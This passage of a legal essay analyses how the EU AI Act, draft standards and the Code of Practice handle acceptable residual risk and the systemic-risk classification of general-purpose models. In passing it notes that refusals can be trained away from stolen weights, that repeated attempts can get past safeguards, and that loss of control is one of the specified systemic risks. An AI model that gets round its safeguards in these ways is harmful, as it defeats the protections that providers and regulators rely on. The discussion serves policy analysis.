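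Article 9's rule on residual risk is weaker than it first appears, because Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. If most large employers in a city buy the same hiring tool, for example, an applicant whom it underrates may be turned down by all of them. The provider can do little about its own market share, so on a literal reading this risk is outside Article 9, and no one has to judge it acceptable.

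### Who judges, and by what criterion?

Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. In practice the provider does, because it runs the risk management system and usually assesses its own compliance. Outside assessors have a role for AI in some regulated products, but among the Annex III uses, the Omnibus mentions them only for biometric systems. The hiring tool's provider therefore decides whether the 3-point gap is acceptable. The applicants who bear the risk have no say in the decision, and the employer who buys the tool may never have seen the alternatives.

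The Act does not supply a criterion either. Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from its original impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

One candidate is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle from safety regulation. Under ALARP, some risks are intolerable, some are negligible, and those in between are tolerable only if the responsible company keeps reducing them until any further step would cost grossly more than it was worth. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* maps these bands onto the prohibited, minimal-risk and high-risk tiers respectively, and reads Article 9(5) as an ALARP duty.

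The wording partly supports this reading. Article 9(3) refers to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate, and Article 9(4) to an "appropriate balance" in implementing the requirements. But providers must reduce risks by design as far as "technically feasible", with no mention of cost. If the provider could narrow the gap from 3 points to 1 by spending EUR 5 million, ALARP might excuse it from doing so, while a literal reading of the design duty would not.

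### Can a risk to fundamental rights be acceptable?

ALARP was developed for physical dangers such as explosions and falls, where engineers routinely compare the cost of a safeguard with the injuries it prevents. This comparison is poorly suited to fundamental rights. A minority applicant whom the tool rejects gains nothing when 10,000 other people get an answer sooner, and a right against discrimination is meant to protect the applicant from having their loss weighed against such benefits to others. Gasiola and colleagues cite several legal scholars, including Yeung and Bygrave, for the view that measuring the value of a fundamental right may be contradictory in itself. In its impact assessment, the Commission accepted that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

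Gasiola and colleagues think the two can be reconciled. Courts already weigh one right against another, and each decision shows which interference the judges considered worse. With enough decisions, one can rank interferences by severity, even without a unit of measurement. Courts also sometimes put a monetary value on an interference. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay EUR 400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country.

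The ranking is a good answer to the complaint that rights cannot be compared at all, but the damages are a poor one. A court awards damages after a breach, and the award does not set a price at which the Commission may transfer the next person's data.

Much of the difficulty arises because "risk to rights" is used for different things. EU law allows proportionate interference with most rights as long as it respects their essence, so a provider can reasonably judge a limited intrusion into applicants' privacy acceptable. It can also accept a small chance of an unlawful decision, since no recruitment process, human or automated, can rule that out. But it cannot judge a violation acceptable when it knows the violation will happen.

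The 3-point gap is close to that last case. Although it only slightly lowers any one applicant's chance of an interview, it leads to a predictable number of lost interviews across thousands of applicants. Under EU equality law, an apparently neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Whether the gap is acceptable therefore depends largely on a legal justification, which a risk matrix cannot provide. Even *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm*, which favours ALARP, says that residual bias leading to systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable.

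### The draft risk-management standard

Many providers will look to a technical standard for the missing criterion. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have published a draft for comment, prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026). It requires each provider to set its own objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, and gives no acceptable levels itself. The hiring company would have to document its 5-point limit and the evidence for it, but it could have chosen 2 or 8 points instead.

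The draft puts its criteria for risk acceptance in the main requirements, with separate processes for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk. In this respect it is stronger than the April draft for the Cyber Resilience Act, which put its unfinished section on risk acceptance in an informative annex. The draft also states that it is not intended for managing risks faced by organisations, so a company cannot simply reuse the risk appetite it applies to its own finances. But the advice on setting criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, where providers need the most help, is only in an informative annex.

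Progress on the draft standard has been slow. It went out for enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The German consultation closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A companion standard on quality management is further ahead, since its approval vote closed in June 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

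To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry. They would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the risk-management standard takes this route, an objection to how it handles acceptability might not change the first edition.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, object that no major AI framework defines "acceptable risk" numerically, whereas aviation requires that a critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that a public authority, rather than the provider, set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions to which it applies. A statistical test would then establish an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, without access to its inner workings.

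The test is attractive because a public body makes the value judgement and engineers only do the measuring. It seems best suited to the paper's own example, an automatic braking system, where everyone agrees what a failure is. For the hiring tool, people disagree about which measure of fairness to use, and it may be impossible to identify any single decision as the error. The test also deliberately excludes malicious attacks.

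### Prohibitions and the severity-first reading

In the prohibited tier, likelihood often plays no part. Gasiola and colleagues explain why by starting from expected risk, the most obvious way to "combine" probability and severity:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harmful event, P(E) is its probability, s(E) is its severity, and the sum covers all possible events. The formula has what they call a blind spot, because an extreme harm can look minor if it is improbable enough. Take two systems, each with one possible harm:

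| System | Probability | Severity | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| B | 1 in a million | 100,000 | 0.1 |

If the threshold for high risk is 1, system A is high-risk and system B is unregulated, although B's worst outcome is 10,000 times as bad as A's.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act avoids this by looking at severity first. A regulator sets aside systems whose potential harm falls below a severity threshold and estimates probability only for the rest. With a threshold of 1,000, the regulator would examine system B and drop system A, the reverse of the earlier result. A regulator that started with probability would select yet another group.

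Gasiola and colleagues' best evidence is Article 5(1)(h), which bans real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, subject to exceptions, however often it would cause harm. Other bans do mention probability. Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, applies only if the system causes significant harm or is "reasonably likely" to do so. Gasiola and colleagues treat this as a secondary check on practices that the legislature had already singled out as severe. They read the high-risk tier in the same way. On their reading, Annex III lists uses with severe potential effects, and a provider can then rely on low probability to leave the tier under Article 6(3).

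The reading works well for the bans but less well for Article 6(3), whose four conditions describe what a system does. A tool that performs a narrow procedural task may pose little risk because its mistakes are unlikely to cause harm or because any harm would be minor, and the article does not separate these cases. Purpose also matters, since the Act bans emotion recognition at work but permits it for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion on the employee is much the same.

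Gasiola and colleagues allow for this by adding a balancing exercise. They weigh the expected risk against the benefits of the system's purpose, and then the reduction in risk from regulation against the cost of regulating. On their account, the Act assigns the lowest tier that brings the balanced risk down to an acceptable level. This description of what legislators do is helpful, but it takes the acceptable level as given.

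A severity-first approach also fails to account for frequent minor harm. One post on a social network may affect a user's mood only slightly, but thousands of them can damage the user's health. A regulator who first assessed the severity of each post would not go on to consider how many there were.

The newest prohibitions in Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026, cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to a recital of the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A general image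 generator that very occasionally produces such output despite its safeguards can therefore stay on the market. The legislature banned these practices because of their severity, but whether a particular product is lawful can depend on its residual risk.

### The precautionary principle

The prohibitions resemble the precautionary principle, an older idea in EU law that developed in environmental and health regulation. Under that principle, authorities may act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established whether it will occur, but they still need a risk assessment.

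Precaution explains some of the bans well. Nobody knows how constant face recognition in public would affect people's willingness to join a protest, and by the time researchers could measure the effect, it might be hard to undo. Precaution is a less convincing explanation for other bans. Uncertain evidence of harm was not the reason the legislature prohibited AI-generated abuse material. A recital of the Omnibus describes the practices in Article 5 as particularly harmful, contrary to certain EU values and in violation of certain fundamental rights. Better data could show that a precautionary ban was unnecessary, but it would not make a practice acceptable if the objection is that the practice is wrong in itself.

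### Risk hacking

When providers assess their own risks, they can choose the method that gives the most convenient answer. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and warn that it could put systems in too low a tier. Providers have the same choices in the risk management that Article 9 requires.

A provider can make a risk look small by defining the harmful event narrowly. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1 in 100 applicants because of a hidden bias. The provider can report a 1% probability of harm per application. If 20,000 people apply in a year, it could just as accurately report about 200 victims and a near certainty that the tool will harm someone.

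Another way is to collect little data. If the provider tests the tool on only 50 applicants, it has a 61% chance of seeing no wrongful rejections (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Someone who equates probability with observed frequency would then put the risk at zero, so the provider benefits from testing few applicants. A more cautious analyst would use the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 6% for the same 50 results.

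Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make manipulation easier to spot but would not determine which estimate to use. The Commission's draft guidelines address a simpler form of evasion. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* explains that a provider cannot escape the high-risk tier with a disclaimer or a narrow description if customers will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose.

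### Minimal risk as accepted risk

Most AI is in the lowest tier. *Risk levels*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters, product suggestions and computer games as examples of systems with few or no obligations. These systems can still do harm, for example when a spam filter hides a job offer. Gasiola and colleagues interpret the tier as the legislature's decision to accept such risks because the burden of regulating them would outweigh the benefits.

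This is acceptable risk in the full sense, but the legislature accepted it for a whole category at once. The tier contains every system that is not in another tier, including systems nobody had thought of in 2024, whose risks the legislature can hardly have weighed. The Commission can correct mistakes by adding uses to Annex III if they are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Until it does, the AI Act only encourages providers to follow voluntary codes, although data protection and other laws still apply.

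### Compliant systems that still present a risk

A market surveillance authority can overrule a provider's judgement under Article 9. Under Article 82, it may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. It must then require the provider or another responsible company to remove that risk. It must also inform the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. Article 57 of the Cyber Resilience Act grants a similar power, but only for significant cybersecurity risks.

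Article 79 of the AI Act takes its definition of "a risk" from the EU's market surveillance regulation, under which a product presents a risk only if its potential for harm exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. The authority therefore applies its own acceptability test, again without a numerical threshold.

Article 82, which covers compliant systems that still present a risk, makes more sense if a provider can comply with Article 9 by reaching a sound judgement on the evidence it had, even if an authority later disagrees. If compliance required the residual risk to be acceptable in fact, a system with an unacceptable risk would not comply, and Article 82 would rarely apply. Article 82 could also cover risks that Article 9(3) leaves out, such as the effect of most employers in a city using the same hiring tool.

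### When the rules apply

Article 82 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82*, but the high-risk requirements that it presupposes have not. The Omnibus postponed them, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready:

| Start date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
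| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the hiring company makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to private employers without ever judging the 3-point gap acceptable under Article 9. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

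## The AI Act's systemic-risk definition and test

The AI Act assigns an AI system to a tier largely by its use, such as recruitment or face recognition in public. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, because other companies can build it into products as different as a tutoring app and a bank's help desk, so the Act sorts these models differently. It gives most of their providers duties on documentation and copyright, and adds heavier duties for providers of models "with systemic risk". Although the Act defines risk by probability and severity, it identifies systemic-risk models by their capabilities, and in practice mostly by how much computation was used to train them.

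### The definition, element by element

Article 3(65), in the European Commission's text of the Act, defines systemic risk through four elements:

- It is a "risk", which under Article 3(2) means a combination of the probability of harm and its severity.
- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of their reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
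- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning that it can spread from a model into the many products that other companies build on it.

Only the word "risk" in the definition refers to probability. A harm is "reasonably foreseeable" if a careful provider could anticipate it, regardless of how often it will happen. A provider can foresee both that criminals will use its model to write scam emails, which is nearly certain, and that a terrorist might ask it about nerve agents, which is rare. "Can be propagated" requires only that the risk can spread.

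The reference to the EU market fits poorly with non-commercial harms. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that damage to democratic debate or to people's dignity may have little measurable effect on trade. They prefer to read "market" broadly, as including the fundamental rights that EU law builds into it, but concede that the wording is inconclusive. Their first choice, though, would be to delete the market requirement.

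Theodoros Karathanasis has a related worry, according to *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, a summary by the French research group Chair AI Regulation. Because the definition uses both "high-impact" and "significant impact", a provider might concede that a risk is significant but still argue that it is not systemic.

Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The name is misleading, because the definition ranks models against one another and does not measure their impact. If every leading model became twice as dangerous, the ranking would stay the same. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem". When better models appear, last year's best model may no longer meet the definition, even though its capabilities have not changed.

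### Three readings of "specific to"

Older models can also help with hacking or produce discriminatory text, which makes it hard to tell which risks are "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings. On the first, the category of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. On the second, only the level of risk must be specific to them, so a familiar risk counts if it is significantly higher in those models. On the third, the risk only has to come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, such as writing text, even if older models share them.

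The readings lead to different answers for the following risks. The figures for expected yearly harm are invented, and each risk is assumed to meet the definition's other elements.

| Risk | Older models | Most advanced models | Specific category? | Specific level? | Capability present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with cyberattacks | EUR 10 million | EUR 30 million | No | Yes | Yes |
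| Inventing false facts about people | EUR 50 million | EUR 50 million | No | No | Yes |
| Carrying out a whole cyberattack unaided | None | EUR 20 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition but conclude that the second reading prevails, because it fits the general definition of risk in Article 3(2) and the statement in Recital 110 that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. They also cite the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which they interpret as reserving the term "high-impact" for abilities beyond ordinary text or image generation. The second reading can produce odd results. In the table, invented facts do the most harm but are not a systemic risk, because the advanced models are no worse than the older ones.

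Hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, are a real example of this problem. Hacker and colleagues cite hallucination rates of 40% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. They therefore see at best a "narrow road" to treating hallucination as a systemic risk, such as the argument that advanced models express falsehoods more convincingly. Yet they accept large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, partly because people use the most advanced models widely.

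Wide use would multiply false statements too. At those rates, a million answers from the older model would contain 400,000 hallucinations, and ten million answers from the newer one would contain 2.9 million. Popularity is also a weak reason for calling either risk specific to high-impact capabilities, because it is not a capability itself.

The second reading makes likelihood more important to the definition, because someone has to compare the probability and severity of a harm across two generations of models. The rules for classifying models do not require this comparison.

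### From capabilities to computation

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication) in total.

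Engineers usually estimate the total for a language model with a short formula:

Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. The factor is 6 because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training corrects the model.

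| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated computation | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Yes |

The formula covers only the main training run. Recital 111 also counts computation used before deployment to improve the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If the company in the second row uses another 4 × 10^24 operations for such work, its total rises to 1.03 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

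The Commission's guidelines favour training computation as a measure because providers can estimate it fairly easily, but call it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) notes that a model may become more capable by computing for longer when it answers a question. Because this happens after training, a provider could improve a model considerably without moving it closer to the threshold.

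Neither the threshold nor the capability test behind it includes the likelihood of harm. Suppose two companies train identical models, each using 1.2 × 10^25 operations. One offers its model to 50 vetted hospitals, and the other lets anyone download it. A criminal is much more likely to misuse the second model, but the Act presumes that both are models with systemic risk because both exceed the threshold.

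The threshold takes likelihood into account at most indirectly. Under Recital 111, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk, so the legislature evidently believed that models above the threshold are more likely to be dangerous. But that belief concerns these models as a group, and nobody has to estimate the probability of harm from any one of them.

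In the AI Act, a model's ability determines whether its provider has the extra duties, and likelihood matters only later, when the provider assesses the risks. The Cybersecurity Act reverses this order, with likelihood first and the attacker's ability second.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and how many people and businesses use the model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the first of these criteria. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

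Of the criteria in the annex, user numbers are the closest to a measure of exposure, but they indicate how far a harm could spread rather than how likely it is. Carey adds that the annex does not explain how to weigh the criteria.

Designation also makes the class of models with systemic risk wider than the definition suggests. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, but a model with modest abilities and millions of users could have an "impact" equivalent to that of the most advanced models. The European Commission accepted this in an earlier explanation, which described systemic risks as large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact".

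### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

ESM3 is a family of AI models for biology. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, judge that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that other researchers think such tools are unlikely to add much real-world danger.

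ESM3 can have systemic risk under the Act only if it is a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, and the guidelines give narrow models of "physical systems" as an example of what is out of scope. They allow exceptions for unusually versatile models, but ESM3 is versatile only within biology. Recital 98 gives more support for including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general.

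Even if ESM3 qualified as a general-purpose AI model, it would count as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designated it, because its training took less than 10^25 operations. Annex XIII would support designation, since it lists biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output. Currently, that example may apply only to models that also handle human language.

Qureshi and colleagues give a training total of 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and report 771 billion training tokens. The usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for a model of that size and about 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The published total therefore probably belongs to the largest version, and repeated passes over the same data could explain the remaining difference.

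If so, the smallest version is also below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Anyone can download it, whereas users reach the larger versions through an online service with safety filters, so the version with the fewest safeguards would be the furthest below both thresholds.

The quickest remedy Qureshi and colleagues propose is for the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3. They would combine this with new guidelines that depend less on human language. Either step could bring the model under supervision without anyone determining how likely it is to contribute to an attack.

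### Before or after safeguards?

A model that can help a hacker may still refuse to do so. Its provider can rely on that refusal to avoid classification only if the Act requires risk to be assessed after safeguards are applied rather than before.

The notification timetable suggests that the test concerns a model's risk before safeguards are applied. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability requirement, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that notification may be due before training is complete. A company planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before it has finished the model or tested any safeguards.

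The provider can then try to rebut the classification under Article 52(2) by arguing that, "exceptionally", its model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics", even though it meets the capability requirement. The provider bears the burden of proof.

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classifying a model as posing systemic risk. Otherwise, they say, the category would include an advanced model with "near-perfect guardrails" that could not really cause systemic harm. They would also require the model's risk to meet the definition in Article 3(65).

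Under Article 52(2), a model can have high-impact capabilities and still not present systemic risk. But Recital 111 states that a model "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". The two texts are consistent if high-impact capabilities are enough by default to establish systemic risk and the provider may prove an exception.

It is less clear whether guardrails can be that exception. The European Commission's *General FAQ* allows a provider to argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or presents no systemic risk "for other reasons", but gives no example of such a reason. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the provider's challenge as based on the model's capabilities. According to Orrick, the Commission considers how far the computation exceeds the threshold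 and what affects the model's actual or expected capabilities.

A safeguard should count for more if it changes what the model can do. Suppose one provider removes detailed virology from its training data, and tests show that the finished model gives no more help with pathogens than older models do. That model lacks the capability, although it may have other dangerous ones. A second provider keeps the virology and trains its model to refuse dangerous requests. The second model still has the capability, and anyone who obtains its parameters may be able to train the refusals away.

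That person would probably not take on the provider's duties, because under the FAQ, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 4 × 10^24 operations, far more than removing refusals normally takes. If the refusals had exempted the original model, nobody would have systemic-risk duties for the unguarded copy. The first provider would also have had no duty to test its guardrails or protect the model from theft.

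These are good reasons to classify a model by the risk it poses without any safeguards that an attacker could remove. Similarly, under the GDPR guidelines, a hospital does not count planned safeguards when it decides whether it needs an impact assessment. The drawback is that even a provider with very effective guardrails must comply with the extra duties.

In a position paper written during the negotiations, Google (2023) argued that computation thresholds "neglect the actual outputs or risk of a model". It preferred performance tests, which "take account of safety measures", and compared them to crash tests for cars. Google had a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objection has some force, because the amount of computation doesn't show how a finished model behaves. However, a crash test measures how well a car protects its passengers in a collision, not how often cars collide,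 and testing a model with its safeguards in place similarly wouldn't show how many people will try to misuse it.

### Uncertainty as a legal category

Nobody knows what harm these models will do, and Carey argues that the AI Act makes this uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. Carey sees this as a deeper problem than a poorly chosen threshold. On this account, "systemic risk" becomes a label for what regulators do not know. Carey also argues that the capability test is circular, because it compares the most advanced models with the most advanced models, and that the computation threshold is "empty", a term taken from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, because it does not indicate which harms the law is meant to prevent.

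Carey uses the EU's fishing-net regulations to illustrate the danger of turning unsettled science into rules. Regulators set a mesh size that let small fish escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned the theory because catching the largest fish removes those most likely to produce large offspring.

Carey also objects that the open definition leaves much of the decision to the companies that create the risk, and that they will tend to prioritise harms they can measure over threats to fundamental rights. Another complaint is that few duties may apply to a product built on one of these models, such as a chatbot, even if the model itself has systemic risk.

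A threshold is still workable when likelihoods are unknown. The first model of its kind has no accident record, so a legislature that insisted on a reliable probability might have to wait for accidents. The threshold also gives companies more advance certainty than Carey allows, since they can multiply their planned parameters by their planned tokens before training starts. Crossing the threshold leads to an investigation rather than a ban. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the mistake mainly results in some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, so the Commission needs its power of designation.

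Hacker and colleagues defend thresholds for similar practical reasons, such as sparing small companies and concentrating enforcement on the most likely sources of risk. But they want the law to separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to supervise. This would keep a clear threshold without implying that smaller models cannot cause systemic harm. It would not answer Carey's objection about the power left to companies, because a threshold determines only who must assess the risks, not how well they do it.

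The test also applies to one model at a time. In finance, systemic risk means that trouble at one institution spreads to others. If 20 banks each used a different 70-billion-parameter model trained on similar data, the models might all make the same error in a market shock and lead the banks to sell at the same time. Hacker and colleagues count such correlated failures as systemic risk, but each of these models could be below the threshold.

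They think the Digital Services Act does better, even though it never defines systemic risk. It lists four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. The duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not their technology is advanced, and the risks need not affect the market. This threshold does not include likelihood either, but Article 34 requires each company to consider the severity and probability of its risks. A list gives companies a clearer starting point than the AI Act's abstract definition, although critics say it leaves too much room for political pressure and negotiation.

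### The threshold in 2026

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It had not done so by 27 July 2026, and the consolidated text of that date on its website still sets the threshold at 10^25. The AI Omnibus entered into force on the same day, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged.

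Carey cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the leading models of 2026 would use 16 times as much as those of 2024. More and more models above the fixed threshold are therefore no longer among the most advanced. Their providers could try to rebut the presumption on that ground, even if the models are as dangerous as they were on release.

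The Commission would have to raise the compute threshold to single out the most advanced models, but lower it to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, because better training methods allow smaller runs to produce the same abilities. Carey reports that about 25 models had exceeded 10^25 operations by 2025, while 63 had reached 10^24 by December 2024. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would thus have more than doubled the number of models it covered.

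### Mitigation without an acceptable level

Once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and other cyber threats. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

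The word "possible" sets no minimum likelihood, so a provider cannot leave a catastrophe out of its assessment because it seems improbable. Likelihood can still affect how much the provider does about it, since Article 3(2) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. "Mitigate" means reduce rather than eliminate, which implies that some risk will remain.

Suppose testers ask a model 100 times for help with a dangerous experiment, and it gives useful help 30 times. After the provider adds safeguards, the model gives useful help in only 2 of 100 attempts. This is clearly mitigation, but if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting useful help, a user who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64).

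Article 55 sets no acceptable level for either figure. It also does not require anyone to judge the remaining risk acceptable, as Article 9(5) does for high-risk systems. For models with systemic risk, that requirement appears only in the voluntary Code of Practice.

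## The Code of Practice: who decides that a systemic risk is acceptable

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice is for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission published it in July 2025, after nine months of drafting led by independent experts. Article 55 of the AI Act requires these providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it sets no test for whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that signs the chapter also promises to go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but it writes the criteria for that decision itself.

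### From a list of risks to an estimate

Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider identifies its model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the market, and it runs lighter tests throughout the model's life.

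To identify the risks, the provider searches five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It keeps the risks that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. It must also include four "specified systemic risks", whatever its own search turns up:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
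- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. It then gathers outside information, such as research and records of past incidents, and tests the model. The testers have to draw out the model's full ability, because otherwise a dangerous model can seem less capable than it is. The provider also traces the path from the model to the harm and keeps monitoring the model after release.

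Measure 3.4 then requires the provider to "estimate the probability and severity of harm". The 2025 study's coding rule would classify the Code as probabilistic because of that sentence. But the estimate does not have to contain a number. A provider may call a risk "moderate", or place it in a matrix as unlikely with a high impact. The Code's example of a quantitative estimate, "X-Y%" multiplied by "X-Y EUR damage", contains placeholders instead of figures.

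### The wording of the acceptance step

Commitment 4 deals with risk acceptance. Under Measure 4.1, the provider must define "appropriate systemic risk tiers" for each risk. The tiers must be "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. They "may additionally incorporate" the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), "risk estimates" or other suitable metrics.

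A provider therefore has to set its tiers by capability, though it may also use probability. The one exception is a risk that tiers do not suit and that is not among the four listed. For such a risk, the provider may define "other appropriate" criteria, which could be purely probabilistic.

The provider must describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify why this method ensures that these risks are acceptable. When it applies the tiers, it must include a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the tests, that the tests missed something, or that users get around the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

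Under Measure 4.2, signatories will develop a model, place it on the market or use it only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Under the glossary, use includes the provider's own use. If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the provider must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

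The decision must take the earlier analysis into account, including its probability estimate, but the Code does not specify how much weight the estimate should have. A provider can call a harm unlikely during the analysis and then base its decision on capability. Under the Cybersecurity Act, too, probability matters at an early stage, but the result depends on ability. The Code's glossary does not define "acceptable" either.

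### Harmful manipulation, step by step

Suppose a provider is assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. In its scenario, a foreign group uses fake accounts to hold thousands of personalised conversations with voters before a close election. The provider reads the research on persuasion, then runs an experiment in which volunteers discuss a policy with the model while its safeguards are switched off. Their support for the policy moves by 6 percentage points on average.

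The company's framework, the document in which it sets out its risk management, contains these invented tiers:

| Tier | Average change in support after one conversation | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 3 points | Ordinary usage rules |
| 2 | 3 points to just under 8 | Training to refuse manipulative requests, and monitoring of accounts |
| 3 | 8 points or more | All of the above, and access for vetted customers only |

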